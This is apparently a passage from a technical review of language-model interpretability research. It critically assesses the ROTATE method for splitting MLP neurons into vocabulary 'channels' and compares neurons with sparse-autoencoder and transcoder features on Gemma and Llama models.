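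The "until" group is itself mixed in several ways, though its tokens all fit one concept. "Till" is a variant of "until", "hasta" is Spanish for "until", and "jusqu" is the start of the French "jusqu'à".

Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the neuron has two distinct functions. Counting channels would overstate the number of concepts. The neuron's negative side has three channels, but "wasn't", "until" and "wait" all suit sentences about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817". Similarly, the channels of another neuron, number 496 in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, include "follow", "orders" and "submission", which a person might label "obedience".

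### How well the channels describe a neuron

The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and some activating texts. For comparison, the researchers took the 15 features of an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) that aligned best with each neuron's gate vector.

Faithfulness is the share of channels whose descriptions pass the researchers' strict version of the activation test, which uses newly written sentences. To measure completeness, the researchers took texts that strongly activate the neuron and found the channel that best matches each text. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from five options, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The table gives the better of two SAE baselines for each test.

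| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | SAE | Random | Completeness: ROTATE | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

ROTATE does better than the SAE features everywhere. But if wrong descriptions pass the faithfulness test as often as the random baseline does, only about 61% of the channels in Llama's layer 18 and 30% of those in Gemma's have correct descriptions.

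The completeness scores are harder to interpret. The test picks whichever channel best matches a text, so the channel's description may suit the text even if the neuron doesn't use that channel. The test also has 50 channels to pick from for ROTATE, but only 15 features for the SAE baseline. A useful control would pick the best match from another neuron's 50 channels.

To test whether channels affect the neuron, the researchers removed one from the weights:

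$$w' = w - \frac{w \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

Removing the gate channel that best matched a text made the neuron's activation on that text fall towards zero, while removing a different channel left the activation close to its original value.

On the output side, the researchers inserted a neuron's output vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat words, and measured what share of the tokens the model wrote were among a channel's top 50. Removing that channel from the vector reduced the share by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, with a standard deviation of 55 to 60 percentage points, so individual channels often affect one another.

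Finally, the researchers took 25 channels from a neuron's gate vector and 25 from its linear input vector, and merged them into descriptions of up to 50 words, one for each sign of the activation. A language model compared these descriptions with Choi and colleagues' labels for 150 Llama neurons. ROTATE's descriptions won 63% to 69% of the comparisons on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. Compared with descriptions based on both activating texts and projected tokens, they nearly tied on the strongest activations and did better on weaker ones.

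The rules of this contest favour descriptions with many themes, because they reward recall but hardly test precision. A description could win if any one of its themes fitted the text, and the judge was told not to penalise the others. For one neuron that fired on "the", the winning description mentioned the definite article and about ten other themes, including workplace interactions, logins and philosophy.

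### Are the channels really part of the neuron?

The paper reports a cosine similarity above 0.95 after 50 rounds, but is inconsistent about what was compared. One appendix gives this figure as the similarity between w and each new channel, while a graph elsewhere gives it as the similarity between w and the vector rebuilt from all the channels. If the appendix is right, every channel points in nearly the same direction as w, so removing any of them would almost destroy the neuron, and the ablation would prove little.

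Only the rebuilt vector fits the paper's other numbers. If N channels have an average cosine of c with w, the average cosine between pairs of channels is at least

$$\frac{Nc^2-1}{N-1}$$

With 50 channels and c = 0.95, that would be 0.90. The researchers report an average of 0.22 in absolute value for their best settings, so c is at most about 0.49. A typical channel is therefore at least about 60° from the neuron's own vector, and removing it takes away at most about a quarter of the vector's squared length.

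The ablation is partly circular, though not trivial. Removing channel v lowers the gate's input on text x in proportion to v · x, and the researchers had assigned each text to the channel with the highest v · x. A larger drop on those texts is therefore expected. The size of the drop is more informative, and comparing it with the drop from removing random directions at the same angle to w would show how much of it is due to the assignment.

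A turn as large as 60° could also bring in tokens unrelated to the neuron. Statisticians know this problem from projection pursuit, the search for directions in which data look unusual. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) notes that most directions through high-dimensional data look roughly normal, so a peaked one seems meaningful. But *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (2026) cites a 2018 result that normal data in high dimensions also contain directions that look far from normal. *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (2023) warns that the search "can spot fake signal amidst complete noise".

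A rough calculation suggests that ROTATE could do this too. Suppose Gemma's 256,000 token vectors were random, with equal lengths and 2,304 dimensions. A vector pointing at one token would give that token a score 48 standard deviations above average, which by itself would add 48⁴/256,000, or about 21, to the kurtosis. With λ at 0.3, the best value in the researchers' tests, the loss would be lowest after turning w about 53° towards that token, even if the neuron had no connection with it. In a real vocabulary, related words have similar vectors, so a turn towards "ride" would also raise the scores of "riding" and "rides". A coherent list is therefore not enough to show that the neuron uses the concept.

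The ranks of the channels' tokens add to this concern. For 20 gate neurons in Gemma, the researchers looked up the ranks of each channel's top 50 tokens in the neuron's raw projected list, and 97.1% were outside the top 200. They take this as a sign that ROTATE finds tokens that the top of the raw list misses. But the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, so a typical channel token scores close to the middle of the raw list. If w were a sum of the channels' concepts, most of those tokens should score clearly above average. Some channels' tokens may be near the bottom of the raw list and balance those near the top. Separate ranks for channels with positive and negative skewness would help to settle this.

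Reading further down the raw list isn't a good substitute for ROTATE. For 20 Gemma neurons, the researchers treated the top 50 tokens as one channel, the next 50 as another, and so on. Faithfulness was 10% and completeness 4%, both far below the 20% expected from guessing. Two concepts of equal strength alternate throughout a list, so each slice of 50 would contain both. The below-chance scores suggest that the judge favored the wrong descriptions, perhaps because they were more coherent.

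The results were stable across repeat runs. With four random starts for each of 50 neurons, matched channels had an average cosine of 0.9, and their top tokens overlapped by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This rules out the random start as the source of the channels, but every run used the same weights, vocabulary and loss. If the loss favours tokens that the neuron doesn't use, it could favour the same ones every time. The starts also varied little, because a random reflection in 2,304 dimensions leaves w almost unchanged, with an average cosine of 0.999 between w and its reflection.

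The faithfulness test gives the best evidence that many channels are real, because it checks the original neuron on new sentences. Descriptions of invented concepts should pass about as often as the random baseline, but ROTATE's descriptions pass two to three times as often. Some channels that fail may be real but badly described. A single channel is therefore best treated as a candidate meaning until the neuron responds to texts about that meaning.

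ROTATE can find only concepts that the vocabulary can express. Avrahamy and colleagues mention neurons that track position in the text or regulate the model's confidence, which may not favour particular words. They chose their main layers partly for how well they align with the vocabulary, and completeness was lower in some others, such as 36% in Llama's layer 8. If ROTATE finds no channel for a concept, that is therefore only weak evidence that the neuron lacks it, especially in layers whose neurons act mainly through later layers.

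### Are neurons the wrong unit?

Both approaches assume that a neuron is too mixed to study as it is. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They treated ordinary MLP neurons as if they were SAE features and ran both through SAEBench, a set of standard tests. They also tested transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with only a few features active at a time. In one version, they kept only the ten strongest neuron activations at each token and set the rest to zero.

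The description score measures how well GPT-4o can predict which of 14 texts activate a unit, using its own description of that unit. The probing score measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from a few units.

| Units | Gemma-2-2B, description | Gemma-2-2B, probing | Llama-3.1-8B, description | Llama-3.1-8B, probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
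| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.85 | not tested | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Ten strongest neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Neurons of a model with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

These results cover one middle layer of each model. The differences between methods look small, but the useful range of scores is also small. Only two of the 14 texts activate the unit, so answering "no" every time would score 0.86, more than any method achieved. The ten strongest neurons have over 90% of the SAE's advantage over the random model in description score, while all neurons together have 30% of it in Gemma and 59% in Llama. The claim that neurons are nearly as interpretable as SAE features therefore applies mainly to the neurons' strongest activations. The probing test provides little evidence either way, since the ten strongest neurons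 did slightly worse than the random model.

SAEs separated linked traits such as gender and profession better than neurons did (scoring 0.17 against 0.04 in Gemma), although Ye and colleagues found this measure unstable. Neurons did better on another measure, because SAEs more often split one simple concept across several features.

One of the researchers also judged 50 units of each kind from their top ten texts, without knowing which kind they were. They found a pattern in 14 of the neurons, 18 of the neurons limited to the strongest activations, 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoders' lead came from superficial patterns, such as a single word or a punctuation mark. Small differences mean little with one annotator and 50 units of each kind. But about 70% of the SAE features had no clear pattern, roughly the same share as the neurons.

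In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, which makes sense for neurons such as 9005. At their strongest activations, these units were about as specific as transcoder features, but they were noticeably more mixed when the samples included weaker activations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features closely copy single neurons. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the features but 58% to 83% of the feature activations. Ye and colleagues found a close match for only 3% of transcoder features, but they set a stricter threshold, studied a middle layer and counted every feature equally, however often it fired. The features that weren't copies of neurons changed more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different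 random start, so it is less certain that the model uses them.

Neurons also work well for tracing how a model produces an answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, about 200 MLP neurons almost fully accounted for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, which is roughly the number of units needed with SAE features. Earlier comparisons often used the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already added together, and needed about 100 times as many units. But a neuron can have one clear role in a grammar task and other roles elsewhere, so a small circuit doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning.

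Single neurons are poor detectors of narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three mixed neurons in layer 22, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded specifically to red.

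The "red" example suggests that the right unit to study is sometimes a small group of neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) finds such groups directly from MLP activations. Its features were about as interpretable as those of SAEs and worked better for steering. If a neuron fires strongly on boats and weakly on anger, a researcher could therefore study the strong activations alone, but should check which other neurons fire alongside the weak ones before interpreting them.
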